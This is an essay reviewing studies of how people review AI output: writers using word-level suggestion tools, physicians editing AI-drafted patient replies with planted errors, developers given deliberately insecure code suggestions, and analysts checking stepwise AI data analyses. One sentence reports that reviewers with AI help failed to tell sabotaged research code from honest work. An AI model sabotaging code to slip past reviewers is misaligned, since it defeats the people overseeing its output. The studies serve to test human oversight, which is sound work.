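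The comments also made students feel more responsible for the result. Their agreement that they were the main contributor to the revision rose from 2.3 to 4.0 out of 5, and their sense of control rose from 3.5 to 4.1. They found the work much harder, with their average rating of mental demand rising from 52 to 81 on a 100-point scale.

Lou and colleagues interpret the extra effort as a sign of deliberate engagement, and the students' interview comments support this. But neither the effort nor the smaller edits show whether the students caught more mistakes. The essays had known weaknesses in grammar and word choice, so the researchers could have counted how many the students fixed, but they don't report doing so. In their conclusion, they call the revisions comparable in quality but give no scores.

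*Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing*, by Arnold and Kim, describes a prototype that gives writers the finest control in this group. The writer builds the AI's revision a word or short phrase at a time, by choosing from a few predictions, as on a phone keyboard, or by typing something else. In a hypothetical example, a Wikipedia editor is offered "a revolutionary", "an innovative" and "a groundbreaking", realises that all three exaggerate, and goes back to read the article before continuing.

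Arnold and Kim propose an amplification ratio to describe how much an interface requires of its user. The ratio is the entropy of the system's output divided by the entropy of the user's input, where entropy is the amount of information in a message or choice. A short prompt that produces an essay has a high ratio, and so does a click that accepts a correction. Choosing word by word should lower the ratio.

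The measure also shows how a writer can have fine control over a draft and still contribute little to it. A choice between accepting and dismissing a suggestion carries one bit of information if both answers are equally likely, and less otherwise. Someone who accepts 99% of suggestions supplies less than a tenth of a bit with each click, so even a hundred such decisions add very little input. Even a writer whose choices vary a lot may be choosing for style, which the ratio can't distinguish from checking facts.

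So far, only the designers and a few other people have informally tried the prototype. The designers have not measured how much control or ownership writers feel, or tested whether choosing word by word helps anyone find errors. They found the prototype useful for trimming and clarifying sentences, but not for larger revisions, because it draws attention to local choices. A writer focused on choosing the next word could easily miss that the paragraph contradicts the one before it.

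## Physicians editing complete AI-drafted replies

Freely editing a complete draft lets a reviewer take in the whole text, whereas choosing each word keeps a writer's attention on small decisions. Physicians edit this way when an AI system drafts replies to patients' online portal messages. More than 100 health systems use such tools, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The physician can send the draft unchanged, rewrite any part of it, or delete it and start again.

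### Four errors in eighteen drafts

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues tested whether physicians catch errors when they are free to edit complete AI-drafted replies. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area worked through 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI draft. Four of the drafts contained planted errors: one misspelt the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one understated the urgency of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

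Of the 20 physicians, 13 to 15 missed each of the four errors or corrected it inadequately, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). The ketoacidosis draft was at the top of that range, since Medical Economics reports that only five physicians flagged the omission. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts, which implies that about 13 physicians missed each of the other three errors. Only one physician corrected all four.

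For each faulty draft, seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent it unedited. Another four to eight edited it but didn't fix the error properly, so roughly two in five of the misses came from physicians who had edited the draft. Researchers who measured engagement by counting edits would have classed those physicians as engaged reviewers.

In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 80% said the drafts reduced their cognitive workload, and 75% considered them safe to use. All but one physician had sent at least one faulty reply, so at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had done so.

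### A good answer about the wrong illness

A physician could read the ketoacidosis draft carefully and still miss its error. In diabetic ketoacidosis, the body has so little insulin that it burns fat for fuel, and acid builds up in the blood. The condition needs urgent treatment but can cause vomiting and stomach pain, as a stomach virus does. The patient's message described textbook signs of ketoacidosis, but the draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses.

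Every sentence of such a reply can be true of stomach viruses, so a physician can shorten it, make the greeting warmer and correct the grammar without finding anything false. To find the error, the physician has to reread the patient's message, form a diagnosis and notice that the reply leaves it out. Biro and colleagues suggest that a plausible answer can stop physicians from considering other diagnoses. They also suspect that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound.

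The misspelt medicine name needs a different explanation, because the error was visible on the page. The physicians may have read the name they expected to see, or noticed the typo and thought it harmless.

All 20 physicians used the same interface, so the experiment can't show that free editing is worse than accept/reject review. Physicians who could only send or refuse each draft might have missed the same errors. The experiment does show that letting physicians edit freely isn't enough to ensure that they catch the errors. Its miss rates are a rough guide to what happens in a clinic, because it included only one error of each kind and no real patients.

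### Typing a change or asking for it

In *Editing with AI*, nine eye surgeons answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways: writing from scratch, typing changes into an AI draft, and telling the AI what to change in a draft they couldn't edit themselves. Three different surgeons answered each question, one using each method. Colleagues then rated the answers without knowing how the surgeons had produced them.

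| | From scratch | Direct editing | Instructions to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts changed | No draft | 34 of 144 (24%) | 51 of 144 (35%) |
| Average length in characters | 90 | 335 | 352 |
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Surgeons had finer control when they could type into the draft, but they changed fewer drafts that way than when they edited by instruction. Raters found the answers from the two methods about equally accurate and complete, but rated those edited by instruction as significantly less harmful. This is some evidence against the idea that finer control leads to better corrections. But nobody had counted the errors in the original drafts, so we don't know what share of them the surgeons caught with either method.

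Each method also introduced mistakes. The AI carried out five instructions wrongly, for example by deleting the second sentence when a surgeon had asked it to remove the third. The interface highlighted each change, which helped the surgeons notice these errors. Direct editing left informal phrasing, punctuation errors or grammatical mistakes in nine answers.

Of the 142 changes to the drafts that the researchers classified, 63 deleted unnecessary material, 43 added something, 9 reworded or rearranged the text, and only 27 corrected wrong or ambiguous content. Some of these corrections were important. One draft told patients that no needle goes into the eye during cataract surgery, and a surgeon corrected it to say that one does. Another told patients to fast for six hours, although the local anaesthetic normally used for this operation requires only two.

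Surgeons also let through advice they wouldn't have given themselves. One would normally tell patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left the draft's advice of one week because it was "not completely wrong". It is unclear whether this was a missed error. Leaving the advice alone was reasonable if one week is safe, but if the surgeon had good reason to recommend two, the patient received worse advice because the AI had written first.

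### How far drafts are from clinicians' own replies

In a much larger study, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how much editing AI drafts would need. They collected 146,000 conversations from the patient portal of a rural American hospital system, set aside about 144,000 for training, and tested the drafts on three sets of messages, 700 in all. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* says the portal uses AI to draft replies. However, the hospital did not use the study's models for live messages, so the researchers estimated the editing load by comparing texts.

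For each message, a language model compared the AI draft with a reply that a clinician had written. It counted the matching content (M), the content the clinician would have to add (A) and the content they would have to delete (D). The score combines these:

F1 = 2M / (2M + A + D)

A score of 1 means the clinician could send the draft unchanged, and 0 means nothing in it is usable. The best commercial model in the study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (since superseded), scored 0.26 with a prompt that explained what clinicians' replies usually contain. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret this score as a 26% reduction in editing. About four-fifths of what the model wrote was not in the clinician's reply, and more than half of the clinician's reply was missing from the draft.

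A large expected edit often reflects a clinician's personal judgement or habit rather than an error in the draft. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the score was 0.24, so clinicians differ from each other about as much as they do from the best model.

Some of the differences look like clinical weaknesses. Models without special prompting or training asked about symptoms in only 2% of drafts, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies. The same models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, versus 34% of clinicians' replies. In one case Dartmouth reports, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug wrote about constant nausea. The physician asked whether she could be pregnant. The AI draft left out that question, an omission like the one in the ketoacidosis draft, and suggested that the medication might require a change in diet.

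The score also assumes that clinicians would keep editing until the draft matched what they would have written themselves. The eye surgeons plainly did not, and busy physicians would often save no time if they did. Tim Burdick, a family physician who worked on the Dartmouth study, guesses that drafts bring a substantial benefit only when the physician edits less than 30% of the content. To save time, physicians therefore have to leave many harmless differences in place while still catching dangerous errors like the one in the ketoacidosis case, which is difficult.

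### Longer reading in live use

In live deployments, physicians reply to real patients and can ignore the AI draft. Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, studied 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health. Access to drafts was associated with longer reading times, no change in reply time and significantly longer replies.

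The longer reading time is more simply explained by the AI draft, which physicians now had to read as well as the patient's message, than by more careful checking. Tai-Seale and colleagues did not measure how many errors the physicians caught, so reading time is evidence of engagement at most. The examples in their study are slightly more encouraging. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that physicians kept the draft's pleasantries but made substantive edits.

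Results on reply time vary between hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia et al., 2024) found no change in reading, writing or overall reply time at Stanford, although staff reported a lower task load and less exhaustion. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per reply at NYU, though reviewing and editing the drafts may offset it.

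In these early deployments, physicians and other staff left most drafts unused. The average rate of use at Stanford was 20%, and Hu and colleagues list another deployment with a rate of 12%. Ignoring a draft amounts to rejecting all of it, which is a coarse form of control that staff exercise before any editing begins.

Clinicians' choice of which drafts to use seems to filter out some bad ones. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, used an AI system to label errors in 1,570 drafts from Stanford. The 132 drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 for the drafts they discarded. Wrong patient names, another patient's data and incomplete answers made up a smaller share of the errors in the used drafts than in the discarded ones.

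Some less obvious faults, such as failing to direct a patient to more urgent care, were relatively more common in the drafts that clinicians used. Chen and colleagues had expected this, because a clinician can easily spot the wrong name in a greeting but may overlook a missing warning. The evidence is weak, though. The used drafts had only 36 labelled errors, so an increase of about one percentage point reflects a handful of cases at most. The AI's error labels also matched a physician's exactly in only half of the 100 messages the physician checked. And the labels describe the drafts before editing, so the clinicians may have fixed some of these faults before sending.

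### Fluent drafts and the feeling of authorship

Fluent writing may discourage people from changing a draft, whatever its content. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) asked 297 people with computer science backgrounds to edit abstracts of research papers. Some received the original abstracts and others received versions by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each editor could see extracts from the paper beside the text and earn a bonus if reviewers accepted the edited abstract.

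When editors didn't know the source, they changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI abstracts than in the human ones and were more confident in the result. They also found the AI abstracts more readable, which explained much of their extra confidence. Editors with doctorates, however, made larger changes to the AI abstracts than to the human ones, perhaps because experience had taught them to distrust the smoothness of AI text.

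Telling people that an AI had written the abstract did not make them edit it more. They changed an average of 210 characters, compared with 245 when they didn't know, though that difference could be due to chance. A label may therefore do little by itself to make people check a draft more carefully.

The lighter editing may have been reasonable. When editors didn't know the source, reviewers accepted 71% of the edited AI abstracts and 73% of the edited human ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Hazra and colleagues planted no false claims, so their experiment can't show whether confident editors would have missed one.

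People can also feel that they have made a draft their own when much of the AI's style remains. In the pre-registered study *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, whose hypotheses were published in advance, Baumler, Bao and colleagues analysed the work of 81 people who wrote personal texts such as wedding vows and apologies. For some texts, participants listed the details to include, received an AI draft and spent at least two minutes editing it. They wrote others entirely by themselves.

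The researchers measured how similar the texts were with a program that compares writing styles. Editing moved the AI drafts towards the participants' own style, but the edited texts were still closer to AI writing than to what the same people wrote alone. The participants nevertheless rated the edited texts as just as representative of their style as their unassisted ones. Feeling like the author of a text is therefore a poor guide to how much of the AI's draft is left in it. The participants didn't necessarily misjudge their own style, though, because the program may have picked up patterns that they didn't care about.

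Participants reported correcting facts in about 31% of the edited documents. One, for example, replaced "Zoom" with "WhatsApp video call". They had supplied the details themselves, so they could check them from memory. But a physician reading a reply about a blood clot has to compare it with the patient's message and perhaps the medical record.

The amount of editing also varies widely between physicians. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a study of AI-drafted notes of clinic visits, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. Differences in the drafts, patients and specialties may explain part of this range, but personal habit probably does too. A hospital that used the amount of editing to measure vigilance would therefore be partly measuring physicians' editing preferences.

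### When light editing is right

A physician who changes very little may have received good drafts. Fourteen of the 18 drafts in Biro's simulation had no planted error, so a perfect reviewer might have edited only four. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* reports that 58% of drafts by GPT-4, an older model, were acceptable without editing. The eye surgeons left most drafts alone, and their AI-drafted answers were still rated harmful less often than the ones they wrote from scratch.

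This is a good defence of light editing on average, especially if the alternative is a hurried one-sentence reply, but a good average can still include a few dangerous replies. In the Mass General Brigham study, 7% of the drafts were judged unsafe if left unedited. If physicians missed two-thirds of the 70 unsafe drafts in every 1,000, as they did with the planted errors, about 47 unsafe replies would reach patients. The true number could be lower, since some unsafe drafts may be easier to spot than Biro's, or higher if physicians become less watchful as errors become rarer.

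Hit and false alarm rates would show whether physicians who edit lightly are changing the drafts that contain errors. But a physician may edit a sound draft just because they prefer different wording, and that edit is not a false alarm. Researchers would need to ask physicians why they made each change, or count only the changes that alter the medical advice.

Human review can remove a large share of errors under favourable conditions. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. Reviewers can see a misheard word on the page and question it. *For the record* warns that omissions may be particularly hard to find, because reviewers have to notice that something is missing. A physician with half a minute for a reply would therefore probably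 do more good by rereading the patient's message than by improving the draft's sentences.

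## Programmers given insecure suggestions, in fragments or in whole blocks

A programmer can check AI-written code by running it, an option that a physician reading a draft reply doesn't have. But working code can still be insecure. For example, it may save and retrieve customers' passwords correctly while leaving them easy to steal. To find such a flaw, the programmer has to read the code with security in mind or compare it with a source they trust.

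AI coding tools differ in how much code they suggest at once. A completion tool suggests the next fragment as the programmer types, such as the settings for a function. A generation tool takes a request in plain English and returns a whole block of code. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) gave developers one of the two kinds of tool and deliberately made the suggestions insecure.

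### Four planted flaws

Thirty professional developers took part, 12 of whom worked mainly in cybersecurity. Ten had a completion tool, ten had a generation tool and ten had no AI tool. Oh and colleagues did not tell the developers that the tools would suggest insecure code, because the study was meant to show how they normally worked.

Each developer wrote three short programs. One encrypted social security numbers, one fetched student records from a database, and one looked up the internet address of a domain name. The encryption program could have two flaws: a fixed key, which would let anyone who read the code decrypt the data, and a weak encryption method. The other two programs could each let an attacker insert their own commands, so there were four checks per developer.

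| Check | Planted flaw adopted: completion | Planted flaw adopted: generation | Any flaw: completion | Any flaw: generation | Any flaw: no tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 40% | 90% | 80% | 100% | 44% |
| Encryption method | 30% | 80% | 30% | 80% | 11% |
| Database query | 30% | 90% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Domain lookup | 30% | 70% | 50% | 70% | 20% |
| All four | 13 of 40 | 33 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 34 of 40 | 16 of 38 |

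The 40 results in each group come from only ten people, so they aren't independent. But the results for each person in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* show the same difference. Seven of the ten generation users adopted all four planted flaws. None of the ten completion users adopted all four, and three of them adopted none.

The gap is smaller when the developers' own mistakes count too: 60% of the results were insecure with completion, 85% with generation and 42% with no tool. The group without a tool has only 38 results because one developer did not finish the encryption program. Nine of the ten developers in that group left the database query open to attack on their own, so a bad suggestion could hardly have made that result worse.

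### Avoiding a flaw without noticing it

In most cases, Oh and colleagues did not observe completion users rejecting insecure fragments because something looked wrong, so these results may not show that people examine small suggestions more carefully.

Most completion users began by searching the web for example code. Five of them pasted in what they found, and the tool suggested nothing when they pasted a complete piece of code. Three others typed in code they had read on a web page. The insecure suggestion could then appear, but they already knew what they meant to write and often ignored it. Most generation users asked the tool instead of searching, so they started from the insecure code.

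The developers' own mistakes support the same conclusion. In 27 results, completion users did not adopt the planted flaw, but in 11 of those (41%) they made a security mistake of their own. The rate for developers with no tool was almost the same, at 42%. If small suggestions had made people more alert to security, completion users should have done better than that, though these numbers are low. Completion seems to have reduced the number of planted flaws that reached the developers, but there is little sign that it raised the share they noticed.

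Developers without a tool also avoided flaws mainly for reasons other than vigilance. Four of them used the same web page, which happened to contain a secure encryption example. Eight wrote a safe lookup program because they left a setting at its default.

One completion user accepted a small suggestion while he was looking closely at that part of his program. He had chosen a secure encryption method, but his program produced an error because another part was incomplete. The tool suggested the weak method, and he accepted it without question. When he then got an error about the length of the key, he accepted the tool's fixed key as well. Afterwards he said, "I just used the code that the tool suggested."

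This developer worked in cybersecurity and had complete control over a fragment a few characters long, but he judged the suggestion by whether it would make the error go away.

Most generation users skimmed the code, ran it and submitted it if the output was right. Three of them did better:

- One replaced the weak encryption method with a secure one but left the fixed key in the same block. She also wrote the lookup program herself, because she worried that seeing the tool's answer would stop her from thinking of others.
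- Another secured the database query and added a defence to the lookup program. He or she also tried to replace the fixed key, but ran into errors, ran short of time and went back to the tool's version.
- A third declined the tool's code for two programs because he wasn't sure that the tool was reliable, and then wrote a flawed key of his own.

The second developer seems to have noticed the fixed key and could edit it freely, but the flaw still ended up in the program. Oh and colleagues counted the repaired lookup program as secure, but the repair was only partial, because the code they published blocks just two special characters and an attacker could use others.

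The third developer's caution reveals a weakness in the experiment. The tools suggested insecure code for every task, so Oh and colleagues couldn't measure how often developers wrongly rejected secure code, or distinguish a general distrust of AI from skill at spotting insecure code.

People may also be less wary of small suggestions than of large ones. In a separate survey of 238 people, mostly students, 51% said they often or always trusted code from completion tools, compared with 12% for generation tools. Only three people mentioned security as a reason for distrusting either kind of tool.

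None of the eight security specialists in the experiment who had an AI tool produced a secure key. Most were familiar with the kinds of attack involved but said they had concentrated on getting the programs to work in the time available. Four specialists per tool are too few to show that expertise is useless, but the result suggests that people often fail to apply what they know.

The percentages are unlikely to hold for current tools. The model had 6.1 billion parameters, which was small even for 2023, and the developers were doing unfamiliar tasks for $12. A better model would probably give programmers less reason to search the web first, so they would lose the protection that searching accidentally gave the completion users.

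### The same code in one review or two

A cleaner test of granularity keeps the code the same and changes only how much of it a reviewer gets at once. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018) did this with code written by people. In the study, 28 developers and students reviewed changes to a small computer game. Half received a new feature and a reorganisation of existing code mixed in a single package, while the other half received the same changes as two separate packages.

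| Total per group of 14 | One package | Two packages |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 853 seconds | 802 seconds |

Reviewers given split changes did not find more defects, but they raised fewer false alarms, the only statistically significant difference in the table. This suggests better sensitivity, though there were only seven false alarms in all, and di Biase and colleagues did not adjust for the number of comparisons they made.

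Reviewers in the second group also rated the changes as better structured and more logically divided, but they didn't understand the purpose of the changes any better.

The packages were much larger than the fragments a completion tool offers, and each one made sense by itself. Splitting code into single lines could have a different effect, because a reviewer may need to see how two lines work together to notice a flaw.

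### Do people who rework AI code write safer programs?

Programmers can also control AI-written code by changing the request, adjusting the tool or rewriting its answer. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues recorded all three in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022). Forty-seven people, mostly students, worked on security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three had an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex, an early code model, and 14 had no AI. Everyone could use the web.

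The assistant had a temperature setting, which controls how varied a model's answers are. The last two columns compare AI users who changed this setting with those who didn't.

| Task | Fully secure: with AI | Fully secure: without AI | Insecure: setting changed | Insecure: setting unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting text | 21% | 43% | 20% | 70% |
| Signing a message | 3% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
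| Restricting access to files | 12% | 29% | 50% | 81% |
| Adding a database entry | 36% | 50% | 20% | 47% |
| Formatting a number in C | 21% | 14% | 25% | 39% |

People with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks. Some comparisons on individual tasks were significant, but a model that combined all the tasks and accounted for people's backgrounds just missed significance (p = 0.056). The evidence is therefore somewhat weaker than Perry and colleagues suggest when they call the code written with the assistant significantly less secure. People with the assistant were also more confident, on average, that their answers were secure.

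Among people who used the AI, those who engaged with it more actively tended to write more secure code. As the table shows, people who changed the temperature gave fewer insecure answers on every task except one, on which neither group gave any. Requests that spelled out the task, supplied the outline of a function or asked for small helper functions also tended to produce more secure code. 87% of the secure answers differed substantially from anything the AI had written.

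The last figure is weaker evidence for free editing than it looks, because it has a simpler explanation. The AI often wrote insecure code, so a secure answer would usually have to differ from it. Perry and colleagues compared each final answer with the closest AI output, so an answer written from scratch would also count as heavily edited. The insecure answers varied widely in how much they differed from the AI's code, so some people changed a lot and still ended up with an insecure program.

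People who know about security may also be more likely to rework the AI's code. Participants without security experience copied 22% of the AI's outputs on the encryption task and 25% on the database task, compared with 9% and 7% for those with experience. Changing the temperature may likewise be a sign that someone is careful or persistent, and wouldn't necessarily help a person who didn't recognise a secure answer.

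Revising a request helps only as far as the programmer knows what to ask for. One participant noticed that the AI's file-opening function didn't enforce the rule against opening files outside a particular folder. The participant added the rule to the request, but the AI's new version checked only whether the file's path began with the folder's name. That check isn't enough to keep people out of other folders, but the participant accepted it.

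### Predicting acceptance without reading the code

If programmers judged each suggestion on its merits, their decisions should be hard to predict without looking at the code. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied about 66,000 suggestions that a large technology company's coding tool made to 113 developers. Developers could accept a suggestion with one key and edit it afterwards.

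Developers who had accepted more suggestions in the past week were more likely to accept the next one. Acceptance was also more common in projects where people had accepted more before, after longer gaps between suggestions, and in older versions of the programming software. A suggestion's length, within the range this tool produced, made no significant difference to acceptance, and neither did its similarity to the code before it.

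Jiang and colleagues predicted whether developers would accept each suggestion using 12 features, none of which described the suggestion's content. The predictions were 97.3% accurate, but always predicting a rejection would have been about 90% accurate, since the published rates imply that developers accepted only about one suggestion in ten. On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, the predictions were still 92.2% accurate.

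This doesn't prove that developers accept code without reading it. The most useful predictor was the software version, which the company says tracks changes in the underlying AI model, so it may partly reflect the quality of the suggestions. A developer with a high acceptance rate may work on code that the AI handles well. Jiang and colleagues also had no measure of whether the accepted code was correct. But the results make it hard to treat an acceptance rate as a sign of careful review. A developer who rejects 90% of suggestions may be filtering out errors, or may find most suggestions irrelevant.

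### Looking longer and knowing what to look for

Programmers seem to look at code for longer when they think an AI wrote it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files. People had written all the code, but some parts were labelled as AI-generated. Different participants saw the same parts with and without the label, so the quality of the code could not explain any difference.

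Participants spent up to 60% more time looking at code with the AI label, and the difference was largest for complex code. Their eye movements were about the same length with and without the label, which the researchers take to mean that they read the labelled code no more thoroughly. Fourteen of the 32 participants used the request shown in the label, either to check the code against it or to understand the code's purpose. This seems sensible, since the request gives the reviewer something outside the code to compare it with.

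The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues did not score how many the participants found. They cite earlier eye-tracking research in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more faults, so the extra time may have helped participants find them. Participants could also have spent that time reading the label and the request.

Studies that do examine the resulting code are less encouraging. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers completed tasks with and without the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Copilot helped them write code that worked, but nobody produced a fully secure program with or without it. The developers knew the researchers would evaluate security, but only a few explicitly considered it when they used Copilot.

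*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 coding sessions in which only two participants caught security problems that the task had not mentioned, and neither needed finer control over the code to do so. One saw immediately that the AI's code would let any user change another user's profile. The other asked the AI whether there were other security concerns, and the answer included one that the participant had not thought of.

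Warnings can help, though many people still accept insecure code after seeing one. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, asked 76 freelance developers to write code for storing passwords. In three of the four conditions, an AI assistant suggested an insecure method. Among developers who were warned that the AI's suggestion was insecure, 32% still accepted a weak suggestion, often feeling confident that it was secure.

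More time and AI help may not be enough to catch a fault that someone has disguised. In a 2026 test, people with AI help and about two hours per project did not reliably tell sabotaged research code from honest work.

A clear instruction can make a large difference for ordinary flaws. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) gave 80 freelance developers a password-storage task. Some received an extra sentence asking them to store the password securely. This significantly improved the security of their code, including when they were also told to use AI. Participants given both instructions scored higher than those who did not use AI.

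The AI tools therefore didn't make insecure code inevitable. Many developers had treated a working program as the goal, and the extra sentence made security part of the task for them and for any AI they asked. That sentence helped because the researchers already knew which property mattered, but a reviewer looking for an unknown flaw doesn't know in advance which property to mention.

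## Data analysis split into editable steps

Analysts who ask an AI to answer a question from a dataset also have to look for flaws they can't specify in advance. The AI has to guess what some of the data mean, and it may treat a blank cell as zero or overlook a second spelling of a company's name. The code still runs without an error message and produces a tidy table with the wrong answer.

*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) tested interfaces that split a data analysis into parts people can edit. Unlike most research on writing tools, the experiment measured both how much control people felt they had and how often they missed the AI's mistakes.

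### Three interfaces for the same question

In all three interfaces, the analyst uploads a dataset and asks a question in plain English. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, then writes code to answer it. The analyst can read the code and open the intermediate tables it creates.

The first interface works much like an ordinary chatbot. The AI lists its assumptions about the data, then immediately writes and runs code for the whole task. The analyst can't edit the assumptions or the code, and has to ask for changes in another message.

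The stepwise interface handles one small goal at a time, such as cleaning a column. The AI first shows its assumptions for that step, each paired with an action. The analyst can edit these before the AI writes the code, and can then edit the code. The AI proposes the next step only after the code for the current one has run.

The phasewise interface has three phases, each covering the whole task. The AI lists its assumptions about each relevant column and the desired output, then writes a plan, then writes the code, and the analyst can edit all three. The analyst has fewer chances to intervene than in the stepwise version, and more to read at each one.

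One task was to find the five highest-rated Nivea products. The AI left out some products because it didn't account for the several Nivea sub-brands in the file, and it couldn't rank the rest properly because it didn't extract the numbers from the rating column.

In the conversation, the analyst would get a finished list of five products and have to work out from the code or the data that something was wrong. In the stepwise version, choosing the brand might be its own step, with an editable assumption that the brand is "Nivea". The phasewise version lets the analyst open a table of the most common values in the brand column, where the sub-brands might appear. But an analyst who finds "Nivea" reasonable has no reason to edit it in either version.

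### More control, but no clear drop in missed faults

Kazemitabaar and colleagues recruited 18 people who regularly analysed data and could program in Python. Each person did two tasks with each interface, in varying order, for a total of 108 task episodes. The researchers altered the tasks and data so that each task had two faults to fix. They ran every task ten times on each interface without human help, and the AI failed every time.

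The researchers told participants that finding and correcting the AI's mistakes was their responsibility. Participants had 15 minutes per task and reported when they thought the answer was right. The experimenter then checked it and, if a mistake remained, gave a hint about it.

People felt significantly more in control with the stepwise and phasewise interfaces than with the conversation. They also found it easier to intervene when the AI was going wrong and to verify the result, though the differences for verification only just met the researchers' threshold for significance. But they didn't find the finer interfaces significantly easier to steer or feel significantly more successful with them, and they felt more overwhelmed by information with the phasewise interface than with the conversation.

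| | Conversation | Phasewise | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task episodes | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Declared finished with faults remaining | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Not completed in 15 minutes | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Average time for completed tasks | 543 seconds | 658 seconds | 588 seconds |

In 31 cases, participants declared a task finished while it still had faults. This happened fewer times with the finer interfaces, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .606).

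The counts of uncompleted tasks show the opposite pattern. Someone who runs out of time may never declare a faulty answer finished, so the stepwise version's apparent advantage could come partly from people working too slowly to make that mistake. The two rows add up to 14, 12 and 12, although some episodes may appear in both.

The interfaces also differed in more than step size. The stepwise and phasewise interfaces had a side panel where people could ask questions about the data, ask what a piece of code did, or have the AI rewrite a line, but the conversational interface did not. If the finer interfaces did reduce missed faults, the panel might be the reason.

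With every interface, these analysts did much better than the physicians who missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. If each hint concerned one fault, the analysts dealt with up to 86% of the 216 faults without a hint. They were checking work in their own field, knew checking was their job, and had several minutes for each task. The experimenter had also explained the relevant columns to them, and each hint was a reminder that the AI made mistakes. Since every task contained a fault, the experiment can't show how often they would have wrongly changed a sound analysis.

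### How much could be chance?

A rough confidence interval shows how little the counts settle. Suppose each interface had 36 independent episodes, and people finished too early in 13 of them with the conversation and 8 with the stepwise version. Those are rates of 36.1% and 22.2%:

difference = 0.361 − 0.222 = 0.139

standard error = √(0.361 × 0.639 / 36 + 0.222 × 0.778 / 36) = 0.106

95% interval = 0.139 ± 1.96 × 0.106, or about −0.07 to 0.35

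The stepwise version therefore had a rate about 14 percentage points lower, but the interval runs from 35 points lower to 7 points higher. A 35-point reduction would be a very good reason to adopt stepwise interfaces, and a 7-point increase would be a reason to avoid them, so the study doesn't show whether finer control helps people catch faults.

This calculation is approximate because the episodes weren't independent. Each participant contributed two episodes to each interface, so one careless person could add two premature finishes to the same count, which tends to make the true uncertainty larger. But the same people used all three interfaces, so a careless person may also have added to the other counts. Some of that carelessness cancels out in the comparison, which tends to make the uncertainty smaller. Determining which effect is larger would require each participant's results.

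The counts are also slightly ambiguous. Kazemitabaar and colleagues report 31 episodes of premature completion and 31 hints, but one episode could require two hints. The 13 hints for the conversation may therefore come from fewer than 13 episodes.

The researchers' own test, the Friedman test, accounts for the repeated measurements. It ranks the three interfaces for each participant and checks whether some rank consistently higher than others. But with only two tasks per interface, many participants probably had tied scores, and the test doesn't use the size of the differences, so it could easily miss a useful effect.

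Settling the matter would require a much larger experiment. If the true rates were 36% and 22%, researchers would need about 165 independent episodes per interface for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, whereas Kazemitabaar and colleagues had 36.

### Reasons to edit and reasons to hold back

The interviews help explain why editable steps might make people more critical. One participant said that when the assumptions were fixed, they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical". Being able to change an assumption seems to have prompted this person to question it.

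Small steps also made people more willing to edit. One participant was "not scared" to change what the AI was doing because each step had only a couple of lines. Others said working in steps made them reflect on each block of code or think about unusual cases. In a task about Korean dramas, a participant using the phasewise version found one of the two faults when a column's statistics showed some genres labelled "Unknown", and immediately corrected the assumptions.

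But another participant felt less need to validate the result because they had already inspected each step. This could be a problem when each step looks reasonable by itself but the error is in how the steps fit together, or in something missing from all of them.

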